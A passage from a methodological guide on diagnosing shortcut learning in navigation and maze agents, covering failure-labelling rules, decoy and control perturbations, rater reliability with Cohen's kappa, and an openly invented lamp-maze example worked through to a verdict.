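| Execution error | Pursues the right target but does not finish, for example because it drops the object or runs out of time |
| Early stop | Ends the episode itself, away from the goal, the decoy and the old location |
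| Stall | Stops making effective moves, away from any decoy |
| Oscillation | Repeats a short cycle of positions or actions |
| Wandering | Keeps moving without approaching the goal or the decoy |

If a robot closes its gripper on the empty spot where a bottle used to stand, the failure counts as a return to the old location. In a maze, if the tester moves the cheese but leaves the dish behind as a decoy, the tester can't distinguish a return to the old location from a move to the decoy, because the dish is still on the old square. Moving the cheese and the dish to different squares separates the two failures.

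### Hand-labelled failures in simulated homes

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) built agents to find objects in simulated homes. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, they ran two versions of an agent on 300 episodes and labelled the failures by hand, 125 for one version and 151 for the other. They then wrote numerical rules that approximate most of their labels. The table gives six of these rules. A cell is a cube of space 2.5 metres wide.

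| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Plateau: stuck against debris | More than 50 collisions before the agent enters two new cells |
| Detection: does not notice the target | At its largest, the target fills 2–10% of the picture |
| Commitment: approaches the target, then passes it | In the first 200 steps, the target fills over 10% of the picture and is less than 1 metre away |
| Open: explores an empty area | More than 10 cells visited and fewer than 10 collisions |
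| Quit | No other rule applies and the episode lasts under 250 steps |
| Explore: searches steadily without success | The default when nothing else applies |

The rules matched the hand labels more than 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but the rules describe labels the researchers had already assigned, so they might do worse on new episodes.

Several rules can also apply to one episode. Suppose an agent passes within 0.8 metres of a large, visible chair at step 150, then visits 12 cells with only five collisions. The episode meets the conditions for both "commitment" and "open". The published table does not rank the two, so two people applying it to the same recordings could report different counts.

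In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) labelled 592 failures by their best agent, which they had trained on human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reached a correct object that the dataset had not labelled | 27% |
| Did not get to the right floor | 21% |
| Had the object in view but did not go to it | 20% |
| Got stuck close to the object | 12% |
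| Faults in the simulator's map of walkable surfaces | 9% |
| Went to a similar object, such as an armchair instead of a sofa | 5% |
| Looped around the same places | 4% |
| Other exploration failures | 2% |

Faults in the dataset caused 36% of these failures. The agent's success rate was 70.4%, and it would have been about 78% if the episodes with unlabelled objects had counted as successes. A tester who moves objects around can easily create similar faults, so the classifier needs a label for episodes where the environment caused the failure.

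### SocialGrid's detectors

Hand-labelling hundreds of episodes is slow, and labellers can shift their standard as they get tired. Shindo and colleagues built automatic detectors into SocialGrid, their grid-world game for language-model agents.

| Detector | Fires when the agent |
|---|---|
| Door toggling | Opens or closes the same door 3 or more times within 10 steps |
| Door spam | Uses doors 5 or more times within 15 steps without changing position |
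| Position ping-pong | Visits at most 3 different squares 4 or more times within 20 steps |
| Backtrack loop | Goes forward then back, or left then right, 3 or more times within 15 steps |
| Single-step oscillation | Alternates single steps in opposite directions 4 or more times within 10 steps |
| Turn toggle | Turns 4 or more times within 8 steps without moving |
| Idle stall | Chooses "do nothing" 5 or more times in a row |
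| Task fixation | Repeats the task action 10 or more times in a row without completing a task |

These rules are precise enough that other people can apply them and easily find their faults. As written, the task-fixation rule would fire on the tenth of the 13 task actions in a long SocialGrid task, even though the agent was acting correctly. Setting the threshold above 13 or restarting the count whenever the task advances would avoid this. The turn rule has a milder version of the same problem, because an agent also makes four quarter turns to look all the way around.

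Shindo and colleagues report the share of steps that each detector flags, not the share of episodes that fail in that way. Phi4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, was in an idle stall for 3.2% of its steps. In episodes of 500 steps, that could mean 16 idle steps in every episode, or 160 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine.

The detectors also leave many failures unexplained. The strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, had no idle stalls, and the detectors flagged only about 1.4% of its steps in total. Yet without help it completed only about half of its tasks. Most of its failures must be of another kind, probably inefficient wandering, for which SocialGrid has no detector.

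### GG-Nav's five stages

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GG-Nav*, give each failed episode exactly one label by asking how far the agent got. Their agent draws a box around each candidate object it sees and gives the object an identity number, so the simulator can check whether it recognised the target. A program applies these rules:

1. The target never appeared in the agent's view: exploration error.
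2. The target appeared, but the agent never identified it as the target: grounding error.
3. The agent identified the target, then lost it or switched to another object: tracking error.
4. The agent kept the right target but finished at least 1 metre away: reaching error.
5. The agent finished less than 1 metre away but more than 0.25 metres: stopping error.

The 0.25-metre limit is stricter than the one used by Ye and colleagues and by Ramrakhya and colleagues, who counted a stop within 1 metre as a success if the object could be seen from there. On HM3D, a set of scanned homes, the full GG-Nav agent had 32 stopping errors in 1,000 episodes. Counting those as successes would have raised its success rate from 72.3% to 75.5%.

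The published counts show how much the classification of failed episodes depends on the available labels. The table compares the full agent with a version that saw the same images but did not draw boxes.

| Benchmark and version | Exploration | Grounding | Tracking | Reaching | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, without boxes | 107 | 141 | – | – | 85 |
| HM3D, full agent | 92 | 122 | 4 | 27 | 32 |
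| VL-LN, without boxes | 123 | 143 | – | 23 | 27 |
| VL-LN, full agent | 137 | 103 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| CoIN, without boxes | 26 | 141 | – | 17 | 59 |
| CoIN, full agent | 29 | 126 | 23 | 25 | 28 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that drawing boxes cut stopping errors by an average of 49.4%. But the version without boxes doesn't record which object it is following, so its failures can't be labeled as tracking errors. On HM3D, it has no reaching errors either. Failures that would have fallen into those categories presumably ended up in others.

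Adding the last three columns together avoids most of this problem. Failures after the agent had found the target fell from 85 to 63 on HM3D, but stayed at 50 on VL-LN and 76 on CoIN. Over VL-LN's 500 episodes, the full agent found the target 260 times and then failed 19% of the time, while the version without boxes found it 234 times and then failed 21% of the time. So the boxes probably helped the agent finish, but by much less than 49.4%. Even this comparison is rough, because the grounding label is also defined by the boxes, so the version without them must have been judged in some other way.

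A shortcut test often compares agents that keep different records, or one agent under different software. The classifier should therefore use only information available in every condition, such as positions and actions.

### An ordered set of rules

For the mouse, a recording of its position and direction at each step is enough. The rules below use five features, with all distances measured along the shortest open path.

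| Feature | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time near the decoy | Share of the last 20 steps spent within one square of the decoy |
| Net displacement | Distance between the mouse's positions at the start and end of the last 20 steps |
| Revisited share | Share of the last 20 steps that end on a square the mouse had already occupied during those steps |
| Repeated cycle | A sequence of 2 to 6 different positions and directions that occurs three times in a row at the end |
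| Progress | How much closer the mouse came to the goal during the last 20 steps |

The program tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies.

```
LABEL(failed episode):

  if the software failed or the goal was unreachable:
      return INVALID

  if the agent chose STOP within 1 square of the decoy
     or time near the decoy >= 50%:
      return DECOY CAPTURE

  if the same is true of the old goal location:
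      return RETURN TO OLD LOCATION

  if the agent ended within 1 square of the goal
     or progress >= 10 squares:
      return EXECUTION ERROR

  if the agent chose STOP:
      return EARLY STOP

  if position and direction were constant for the last 10 steps:
      return STALL

  if there was a repeated cycle
     or (revisited share >= 80% and net displacement <= 2 squares):
      return OSCILLATION

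  if the agent changed square in at least half of the last 20 steps:
      return WANDERING

  return UNCLASSIFIED
```

The cycle rule includes direction so that a mouse turning left and right on the spot counts as oscillating, while one pushing against a wall counts as stalled. The decoy should be at least five squares from the start, or a mouse that never moves could be labelled as decoy capture. It should also be at least that far from the goal and the old location, so that no square counts as near both the decoy and one of them. If many episodes are unclassified, the tester should watch some of them before trusting the other counts.

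### How order and thresholds change the counts

Suppose this mouse has no stop action, and the rules give its 35 failures the labels in the middle column. The right-hand column shows the labels the failures would get if the stall and oscillation rules came first.

| Label | Decoy rule first | Movement rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy capture | 18 | 1 |
| Execution error | 3 | 3 |
| Stall | 4 | 12 |
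| Oscillation | 4 | 13 |
| Wandering | 6 | 6 |

Rules about where the agent ended up should come before rules about how it was moving, because an agent that stays near a dish will almost always sit still or pace. Of the 18 captured mice, 8 sat beside the dish, 9 paced next to it, and one circled it irregularly. If the movement rules came first, 17 of these episodes would be classified as stalls or oscillations, and a reader would conclude that the mouse had lost its skill.

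Putting the decoy rule first also has a drawback, because a mouse that gets stuck near the dish by accident counts as captured. A stricter threshold removes only some of these cases. The next table shows different thresholds for the share of the last 20 steps that the mouse must spend near the dish. For the control perturbation, which leaves the dish under the cheese, the program uses the square where the dish stands in the paired episode.

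| Required time near the square | Captures with the dish moved | Captures in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| 50% | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 75% | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The number of captures depends a good deal on the threshold, but the difference from the control is large at all three settings. If the difference had disappeared at 75%, the evidence would have been much weaker. Testers should set thresholds using pilot episodes, before the final test, because it is tempting to adjust them until the expected label dominates.

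### Running the same classifier on other failures

To interpret a count of 18 captures, the tester needs to know how many occur without the suspected cause. The tester should run the classifier unchanged on the mouse's nominal failures, its failures under the control perturbation, and a random policy's failures in the mazes with the moved dish. In the nominal and control mazes, the classifier uses the paired square in place of the decoy.

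| Label | Nominal | Control | Dish moved | Random policy, dish moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy capture | 1 | 1 | 18 | 4 |
| Execution error | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Stall | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Oscillation | 5 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| Wandering | 6 | 8 | 6 | 56 |
| Total failures per 100 seeds | 20 | 24 | 35 | 90 |

In this example, only decoy captures rise when the dish moves. McNemar's test on the paired seeds, with 18 captures against 1, gives a p-value below 0.0001. The mouse stalls, oscillates and wanders at about the same rate as in ordinary mazes, so those episodes are not evidence about the dish. The random policy rarely stays near the dish, so the layout alone doesn't explain the captures. But the random policy often counts as oscillating because random steps tend to cancel out, so a high rate of oscillation would be weak evidence of a particular kind of confusion.

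The table gives failures per 100 seeds because shares of failures can mislead. Execution errors drop only from 4 per 100 seeds in the nominal condition to 3 with the dish moved, but their share of failures drops from 20% to 9%. Shares add up to 100%, so when captures increase, the other shares shrink even if their counts stay the same.

Huang, Jing and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with real data in *ScheNav*. They gave a navigation agent a rough map of the home, only a pointed direction, or no guidance, and sorted its failures into three classes: the agent commits to the wrong object, it detects the right kind of object but the episode ends without a correct stop, or it never sees the target.

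| Guidance | Success rate | Wrong object, share of failures | Wrong object, per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough map | 61.4% | 16.3% | 63 |
| Direction only | 34.6% | 62.1% | 406 |
| None | 21.9% | 74.1% | 579 |

The number of these episodes rises by a factor of 9 from the top row to the bottom, but their share of failures rises by a factor of only about 4.5 because the total number of failures doubled.

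The tester can also compare each seed's result with its result in nominal conditions, where the mouse had solved 20 of the 35 seeds and failed on the other 15. If 15 of the 18 captures are among those 20 seeds, the dish probably accounts for many of the new failures. The tester should look at successful episodes too, because a mouse that visits the dish first and then finds the cheese counts as a success. If the mouse does this often, the dish affects its behaviour more than the failures suggest.

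### What else could cause each pattern

Even a large excess of one label can have more than one explanation. The table lists the common ones and a way to check each.

| Label | What it suggests | What else could cause it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy capture | The agent follows the cue | It mistakes the decoy for the goal, or the instruction fits both | Show each object alone; make the instruction unambiguous |
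| Return to old location | The agent relies on position | It replays memorised moves, or many routes lead there | Change the starting square |
| Execution error | The agent knows the target but lacks a skill | The success limit is too strict, or the dataset has a fault | Vary the limit; watch the recordings |
| Early stop | The agent wrongly takes the task as finished | Training made stopping attractive in difficult episodes | See whether it stops early on hard nominal episodes |
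| Stall | The agent has no useful response to the new view | An obstacle, or output the software can't read | Inspect collisions and error logs |
| Oscillation | Two cues pull the agent in different directions | Short memory, or unstable vision | Lengthen the memory; give it perfect object labels |
| Wandering | The agent has lost the cue it used to follow | The goal is hidden, or training rewarded exploration | Run the control; check that the goal is visible |

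A simple classifier would label the wrong-object failures in *ScheNav* as decoy captures. Huang and colleagues attribute them to false detections by the vision system, made worse when several objects of the same kind are present. With no guidance, the agent is told only what kind of object to find, while the test accepts just one particular instance. An agent that goes to the wrong chair has still followed its instructions, and Huang and colleagues say that crediting only one instance is unfair when the input can't identify it.

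An agent may also go past the goal because its training rewarded exploration. One agent that Ye and colleagues tested earned 2.5 points for success and up to 0.25 for entering a new cell, an amount that shrank as the episode went on. Early in an episode, entering ten new cells earned about as much as finding the object. The agent sometimes approached its target and then continued exploring, which the researchers attribute to the extra reward. In a shortcut test, such an agent could go past the cheese even if it had not learned to seek the dish.

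When Ye and colleagues finished the training with a reward for success alone, these failures became rare and early quitting became common. They traced the quitting to the agent's estimate of future reward. In difficult episodes, such as a search for clothes, the estimate was only slightly above zero and sometimes fell below it by mistake, which made stopping look better than continuing. A perturbation that makes the search harder could cause the same quitting even if it didn't break a shortcut.

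*ScheNav* provides the clearest evidence about oscillation. The agent predicts how promising each area is and heads for the best one. In an early version, the predictions depended heavily on which way it was facing. After a turn of 90 degrees or more, its old and new predictions for the same places correlated at −0.15, and consecutive decisions reversed its direction of travel 45.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues then trained it on sequences of views, penalised disagreement between its predictions across those views, and taught it to give less weight to routes behind it. The correlation rose to 0.80 and reversals fell to 10.1%.

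Before this repair, the agent could choose well at a single decision and still fail. A version trained on separate views picked the best place to explore 63.7% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the system it was built on, but succeeded slightly less often (15.6% against 17.2%) because its good choices cancelled each other out. A tester who saw it go back and forth might have blamed competing cues when the cause was inconsistent vision. When Ye and colleagues replaced perfect object labels with flickering, error-prone ones, their agent also began turning repeatedly from side to side.

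The prompt in SocialGrid includes only the agent's last five steps, so an agent walking around a loop of eight squares has no direct record of its earlier visit when it returns to a square. The prompt also includes an instruction not to undo the last move, which may be one reason the oscillation detectors rarely fired.

The best way to find a pattern's cause is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the pattern goes away. When Shindo and colleagues gave agents the best next action from a route-finder, Phi4-reasoning's flagged steps fell from about 6.8% to 0.2%, so its stalls probably came from poor navigation. Qwen3-next-80B's task fixation barely changed, from 1.4% to 1.2%, so poor navigation is an unlikely explanation for it, and the faulty threshold may be a better one.

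Some stalls don't result from the agent's choices. GG-Nav's software records a failure after the model fails three times to produce a usable action. An episode that ends this way belongs under "invalid" if the perturbation is unrelated to the output format. If one condition produces many more invalid episodes than the others, the tester should report that and find out why, since quietly dropping them could bias the comparison.

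### Agents on phones and websites

The features used for a maze agent have counterparts for a phone or web agent. The current screen replaces the square, and the smallest number of actions needed to finish replaces the distance. Progress is the number of required steps completed, such as opening the clock app, choosing 7:00 and saving the alarm. A cycle is a short sequence of screens that keeps repeating.

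The table suggests how a tester could extend the scheme to four ways in which such an agent might fail.

| Pattern | Closest maze label | Measurable sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a pop-up as if it were the task | Decoy capture | Takes three or more actions that serve only the pop-up, or ends the episode there | The pop-up can't be closed without them |
| Forgets the goal after an interruption | Wandering | Completed required steps before the interruption and none afterwards | The interruption erased earlier work |
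| Quits early | Early stop | Declares the task finished or impossible with steps left to do and time remaining | The task really has become impossible |
| Explores for a long time without result | Wandering | Opens many new screens without completing a required step | The needed button is missing or hard to see |

Suppose an agent has to set an alarm for 7:00, and a pop-up offers an update to the clock app. If the agent starts the update, accepts its terms and then reports success, it has probably treated the pop-up as the task. One tap on the pop-up isn't evidence of that, since the agent has to close it to continue.

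Forgetting is harder to establish because the pop-up both presents a rival goal and adds text and steps between the original instruction and the next action. A control interruption of the same length but with neutral content, such as a battery notice, separates these effects. If the agent loses its goal after both interruptions, the delay is enough to explain the failure, but if it does so only after the update offer, the content matters.

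Language-model agents also write down reasons for their actions, which a tester could search for key phrases. Shindo and colleagues classified 64,184 votes in SocialGrid this way. One of their labels, excessive trust in an impostor, could overlap with the others, so the published shares for three kinds of bad reasoning (15.7%, 62.8% and 46.7%) add up to 125% and can't be read as a breakdown of the votes. One of their search patterns for votes without evidence matches the letters "no" followed at any distance by the word "evidence", so as printed it would also match "now there is clear evidence". Screens and taps are a safer basis for labels, because the agent's written reason may be wrong even when the search works.

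### Checking that the labels are reliable

A program always gives the same recording the same label, but that label can be wrong. To check for errors, two people usually label a sample of episodes by hand, then compare their labels with each other's and with the program's.

The raters should not know which condition an episode came from, since someone who expects decoy captures will tend to see them. To hide the condition, the tester mixes nominal, control and perturbed episodes in random order and shows each one as a path on a plain map. Every map marks the cheese and the paired square, whether or not that square held a dish. Both raters work from the same written definitions and do not discuss episodes until they have finished.

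The share of episodes on which they agree overstates reliability, because two raters who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To get p_e, the tester multiplies the two raters' rates of using each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

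Suppose two raters agree on 80% of episodes, and each calls half of them decoy captures and half wandering. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, which is reasonable. If they still agree on 80% but each calls 90% of episodes wandering, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. In this case, the raters never agree on a decoy capture. The 80% match that Ye and colleagues report between their rules and their hand labels could therefore correspond to quite different values of kappa, depending on how common each label was.

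Small samples make kappa imprecise. Its standard error is roughly

√(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

where n is the number of episodes. With 35 episodes, a kappa of 0.6 in the example above has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.86. With 140 episodes the interval is about 0.47 to 0.73. The tester should also publish the full table of which labels the raters confused. Confusing stalls with oscillations hardly affects a shortcut test, but confusing decoy captures with execution errors could reverse its result.

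Language models can now do much of this rating, but two models may agree closely because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two model raters have a kappa of 0.8 with each other, but only 0.6 and 0.5 with the researchers who wrote the definitions. The 0.8 alone would make the labels look more trustworthy than they are. The researchers could also be wrong, especially if they know what result to expect. A blind human rater from outside the project is the best comparison for both the models and the researchers.

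When raters disagree about an episode, a third person can settle the label, but the tester should calculate kappa from the raters' original labels. The tester can then count the disputed episodes in whichever way least supports the suspected shortcut. If the raters disputed 4 of the mouse's 18 captures, excluding those 4 leaves 14, which is still far more than the control's 1.

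## Reaching a verdict: a complete test worked through

A drop in success and a failure label can each have several causes, so the tester has to weigh all the results together. The example in this section, including its numbers, is invented. An agent has learned to escape mazes through reinforcement learning, and every training maze had a lamp beside the exit. The tester suspects that the agent heads for lamps rather than exits.

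Before running any episodes, the tester writes down the claim that the agent goes to the lamp and stays there, whether or not the exit is beside it. The tester then builds 200 new mazes, each in four versions: unchanged, with a different wall texture (the control), with no lamp, and with the lamp moved to a dead end about as far from the start as the exit. The wall layout, exit and starting square are the same in all four. An episode ends when the agent leaves the maze or after 200 steps, so an agent that reaches the lamp can still leave it and look for the exit.

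| Version | Successes in 200 | Success rate | Seeds lost / gained | Retention ratio | Chance-corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 176 | 88% | – | – | – |
| Control: new wall texture | 168 | 84% | 14 / 6 | 95% | −5% |
| Lamp removed | 92 | 46% | 90 / 6 | 52% | −50% |
| Lamp in a dead end (decoy) | 40 | 20% | 140 / 4 | 23% | −81% |

A random policy escapes in 4% of episodes in every version. A script that walks to the lamp and waits there escapes from 6% of the decoy mazes, because the exit sometimes lies on its route. The agent's escape rate could therefore fall by up to 82 points, which easily satisfies the entry rule.

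The decoy lowers success by 68 points (95% interval 61 to 75). The control lowers it by 4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). That leaves 64 points that a change of texture doesn't explain. The next table shows how the failed episodes ended.

| Label | Control | Lamp removed | Lamp in a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the dead end | 3 | (under "other") | 112 |
| Wandering | 12 | 70 | 20 |
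| Oscillation | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Other | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Total failures | 32 | 108 | 160 |

### Four rival explanations

Perhaps the agent does badly whenever a maze looks unfamiliar. The control counts against this, but not conclusively, because a new wall texture is a different kind of novelty from an exit with no lamp or a dead end with an object in it, neither of which the agent had seen in training. Where the agent went is better evidence, because confusion might make it fail but would not obviously send it to one particular square in 112 of 200 mazes.

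The decoy mazes might also be harder. The route to the exit is no longer than before, but an exit without a lamp may be more difficult to spot. If that fully explained the failures, success would fall about equally in the two versions where the exit has no lamp. Instead, it is 46% with no lamp anywhere and 20% with a lamp in the dead end. Suppose the agent escaped with no lamp but failed with one in the dead end on 58 seeds, and did the reverse on 6. The 26-point difference then has an interval of 19 to 33. Those 58 seeds are especially useful because they show that the agent could solve the mazes with an unlit exit, but failed when there was a lamp in the dead end.

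An agent that could no longer navigate would wander or oscillate. These two behaviors account for 84 failures when the lamp is missing, but only 36 when it is in the dead end and 21 in the control. Putting a lamp back, even in the wrong place, therefore restores most of the agent's purposeful movement. The tester can confirm this by measuring the agent's routes to the lamp in the recordings. If they average 8% longer than the shortest path, the agent is navigating well.

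The last rival explanation is that the agent ended up at the dead end by accident. In the control, 3 of 32 failures (9%) ended there. At that rate, about 15 of the 160 failures in the decoy mazes would end there too. The control may understate the accident rate, since an agent that has lost the lamp wanders more and has more chances to end up anywhere. So the tester can take the worst case from the mazes with no lamp and assume that all 24 "other" failures, 22% of the failures in those mazes, ended at the dead end. At that rate, 36 failures in the decoy mazes would end there by accident, but 112 did end there.

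This agent relies heavily on the lamp, and most of its failures with the decoy are goal failures. However, the agent might go to any object that stands out in a corridor, in which case "lamp" is too narrow a description. We could test this by removing the lamp from the maze and putting a vase in the dead end.

### What the 92 successes without a lamp mean

An agent that could only follow lamps would have escaped from very few of the mazes without a lamp. This agent escaped from 92 of them, or 46%, so its reliance on lamps is partial. Those escapes could come from at least three abilities, so the result does not mean the agent is "46% exit-seeking". The agent may recognise the exit when it sees it. It may search systematically, for example by following a wall until it reaches the exit. Or it may keep moving competently and pass through the exit by luck.

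The random policy's 4% is a poor estimate of how often the agent would escape by accident, because a random policy lacks the agent's skill at navigating. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate accidental successes in CoinRun, and the tester can use an invisible exit in the same way. The tester removes the lamp, hides the exit from the agent's view but leaves it working, and runs the same seeds. If the agent still escapes from 85 mazes, seeing the exit helps it very little. If it escapes from only 20, it can recognise exits but prefers lamps when one is available.

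The 40 successes with the decoy also need inspection, because an agent in the lamp maze can visit the lamp first and still escape. In the cheese-and-dish mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that reaches the dish first can't go on to the cheese. Suppose the agent visited the lamp before escaping in 14 of the 40 successes, and never reached it in the 48 failures away from the dead end. Then it reached the lamp first in 126 mazes, the exit first in 26 and neither in 48.

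These counts can go on a scale that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. Each object gets a score, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The lamp's score exceeds the exit's by ln(126/26) = 1.58, which corresponds to choosing the lamp 83% of the time. For about 90% of held-out pairs of objects, scores of this kind correctly predicted which one Brown and Young's agents would choose more often. A preference can therefore be consistent without being absolute, and the verdict need not be either "uses the lamp" or "doesn't". However, the scores also depend on how easy each object is to reach. If the lamp were much nearer than the exit, its score would rise even for an agent with no preference.

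### Combining the evidence

Removing the lamp tests whether the agent needs it, and moving it tests whether the agent goes to it. An agent can do either without the other, as we can see by changing only one result in the example.

Suppose the agent had succeeded in 96 control episodes instead of 168. It would then do about as badly with new wall texture (48%) as with no lamp (46%), so the drop after removing the lamp would be no evidence about whether the agent relies on lamps. The decoy result would be weaker, but success would still be 28 points lower than in the control, and 112 episodes would still end at the lamp. The tester could fairly conclude that the agent is fragile in general and also follows lamps, with 28 points rather than 64 attributable to the decoy. The tester would also have to recount how many of the 104 control failures ended at the dead end, since the original count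 of 3 out of 32 would no longer apply.

Now suppose the success counts are the original ones, but only 10 of the decoy failures end at the lamp, and in 122 the agent wanders. The agent depends on the usual arrangement of lamp and exit, but it isn't pursuing lamps. It may have learned to recognise the two as one object, and so recognise neither when they are apart. That is a shortcut of a sort, since the task requires only the exit, but the result contradicts the tester's written claim that the agent goes to the lamp. The failures look like capability failures. A new claim about the combined object would need new predictions and new seeds.

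In the third variation, success falls to 46% when the lamp is removed but stays at 82% when the lamp is in the dead end. The agent seems to need a lamp somewhere in the maze, but the location doesn't seem to matter. The most likely explanation is that the lamp brightens the picture and the agent can't see properly without it. The tester can check this by removing the lamp and restoring the brightness. Someone who ran only the removal test would have wrongly reported a lamp shortcut.

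Adding the measures into one score can hide differences between agents. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which tests image classifiers on objects with misleading textures, calculates such a score by adding the error rate when object and texture conflict, the rate of choosing the texture, and a measure of the mismatch between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It treats the score as a secondary summary and bases no conclusions on it, because the terms overlap. In the lamp maze, the first two terms are the failure rate, 0.80, and the capture rate, 0.56, which add up to 1.36. An agent that failed in 68% of the mazes and went to the lamp each time it failed would also score 1.36 (0.68 + 0.68), although it would escape from 32% of the mazes instead of 20% and never wander.

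A change in behaviour can also be too small to explain the change in success. Yang and colleagues found that their instruction to put the answer between tags raised web searches on grade-school mathematics by 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy was 11.8 points lower with the instruction. Even if every extra search had spoiled an answer, that would not explain the whole loss, so the instruction probably also reduced accuracy in some other way.

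Evidence from inside the network deserves less weight than evidence from behaviour. Being able to read the lamp's position off the agent's internal activity does not confirm that the agent uses the lamp as a shortcut, because an agent that avoids bumping into lamps has to encode where they are anyway. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* found that how strongly a medical model encodes an attribute such as a patient's age is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

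### When following the cue is legitimate

Using a correlated cue can be reasonable, as when people follow signs to find an exit. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, makes the same point about context in general. It treats a correlated feature as harmful when that feature alone can trigger a prediction, with the real object absent. By that standard, the lamp agent's habit is harmful in 112 mazes. A person who follows a sign into a dead end turns round, but this agent stays by the lamp until time runs out.

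Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts land birds from water birds. The background is a misleading cue if the model is meant to sort by the bird, but if it is meant to sort by habitat, it should use the background, and the bird is the misleading cue. Likewise, going to the lamp would be correct for an agent whose job was to replace light bulbs.

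Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers in 287 papers judged a correlation to be bad. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, but only 12 papers relied on causal definitions. More often, researchers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could cause harm (80) or was not what a person would use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. Non-causal correlations can also be useful; Bell and Wang note that moonlight could help to predict the tide, because the phase of the moon affects both.

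The lamp can meet one of these standards and fail another. A person might well use it, so it passes the test of human-likeness. Whether it generalises depends on where the agent will work. If building rules require a lamp beside every exit, the lamp is a reliable cue wherever people follow them. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which new conditions they have in mind.

A rough calculation helps here. If the lamp is in a dead end in a share r of the mazes the agent will meet, and beside the exit in the rest, its overall success rate is

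0.88 × (1 − r) + 0.20 × r

With r at 1%, this is 87.3%, and with r at 10%, it is 81.2%. Suppose another agent ignores lamps and succeeds 80% of the time everywhere. The lamp-follower does better on average as long as r is below about 12%. That may be good enough for a video game, but it isn't for a rescue robot if the mazes with misplaced lamps are the damaged buildings, where a failure does the most harm. The test establishes what the agent relies on, but someone who knows the intended use has to decide whether that is acceptable.

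### What retraining would add

Suppose the developer trains a new agent with the lamp placed independently of the exit, and it escapes from 170 of the 200 decoy mazes. This shows that an agent of the same design can solve the mazes, and that the original training data was a large part of why the first agent failed. It is weaker evidence about how the data caused the failure, because retraining both removes the reason to follow lamps and gets the agent used to seeing them in dead ends. The verdict on the original agent still has to rest on its own behaviour.

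The developer also needs a comparison agent that gets the same amount of extra training with the lamp always beside the exit. Liu and colleagues ran similar comparisons with their robot, which picked up a distracting object in 68% of trials. That rate fell only to 66% when they doubled the number of ordinary demonstrations, and to 60% when they used generic image noise and dropout. It fell to 36% when they added distractors to the wrist camera's images, placed so as not to block the path to the target.

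In the new training mazes, the lamp's position should be independent of the exit's, so the lamp is sometimes beside the exit. If the lamp were always in a dead end, the agent could learn to avoid lamps, which is the opposite shortcut. The new agent should face all four versions of the test.

A small share of such mazes may be enough, as 2% was in CoinRun. A similarly small share was enough in the cheese-and-dish mazes, even though the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's to encourage reliance on the dish. Where ordinary training needed more, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An agent that follows the lamp has high regret on decoy mazes, so training would keep returning to them even if nobody had identified the lamp as the problem. In the maze where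 the cheese was usually in a corner, this worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. In the maze with keys and chests, one version that estimated it from past attempts did worse than ordinary training.

Retraining from scratch is also safer than training the old agent further. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. After a few million more training steps, a lamp-follower might escape from most decoy mazes but still tend to head for lamps in situations the new training did not cover.

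Yang and colleagues instead left the misleading cue in the training data. They had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. On grade-school mathematics problems with the web-index label, the search rate fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8%. An agent that had stopped searching on all questions would also have a search rate near zero, so a tester should check that the trained agent still searches when a question requires it.

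### A reporting checklist

The report should contain enough detail for someone who did not run the test to reconstruct the verdict, including exactly what the paired episodes had in common. In *LIBERO-MAX*, for example, the two episodes of a pair share the task, the starting state, the policy's random seed and the actions taken before the change.

| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The suspected cue, the behaviour it predicts, the rival explanations, and when the tester wrote them down |
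| Agent | The exact version, how often the cue accompanied the goal in training, and how many separately trained networks the test covers |
| Task and use | What counts as success, and where the developer expects the cue to remain reliable |
| Perturbations | Each change, with sample inputs as the agent receives them, and the checks that the task stayed solvable and the reward unchanged |
| Controls | What each control changed, and which kinds of novelty no control covered |
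| Pairing | The number of seeds and runs per seed, what stayed fixed within a pair, and the result of an empty perturbation |
| Room to fall | Success rates for the agent, a random policy and a script that follows the cue |
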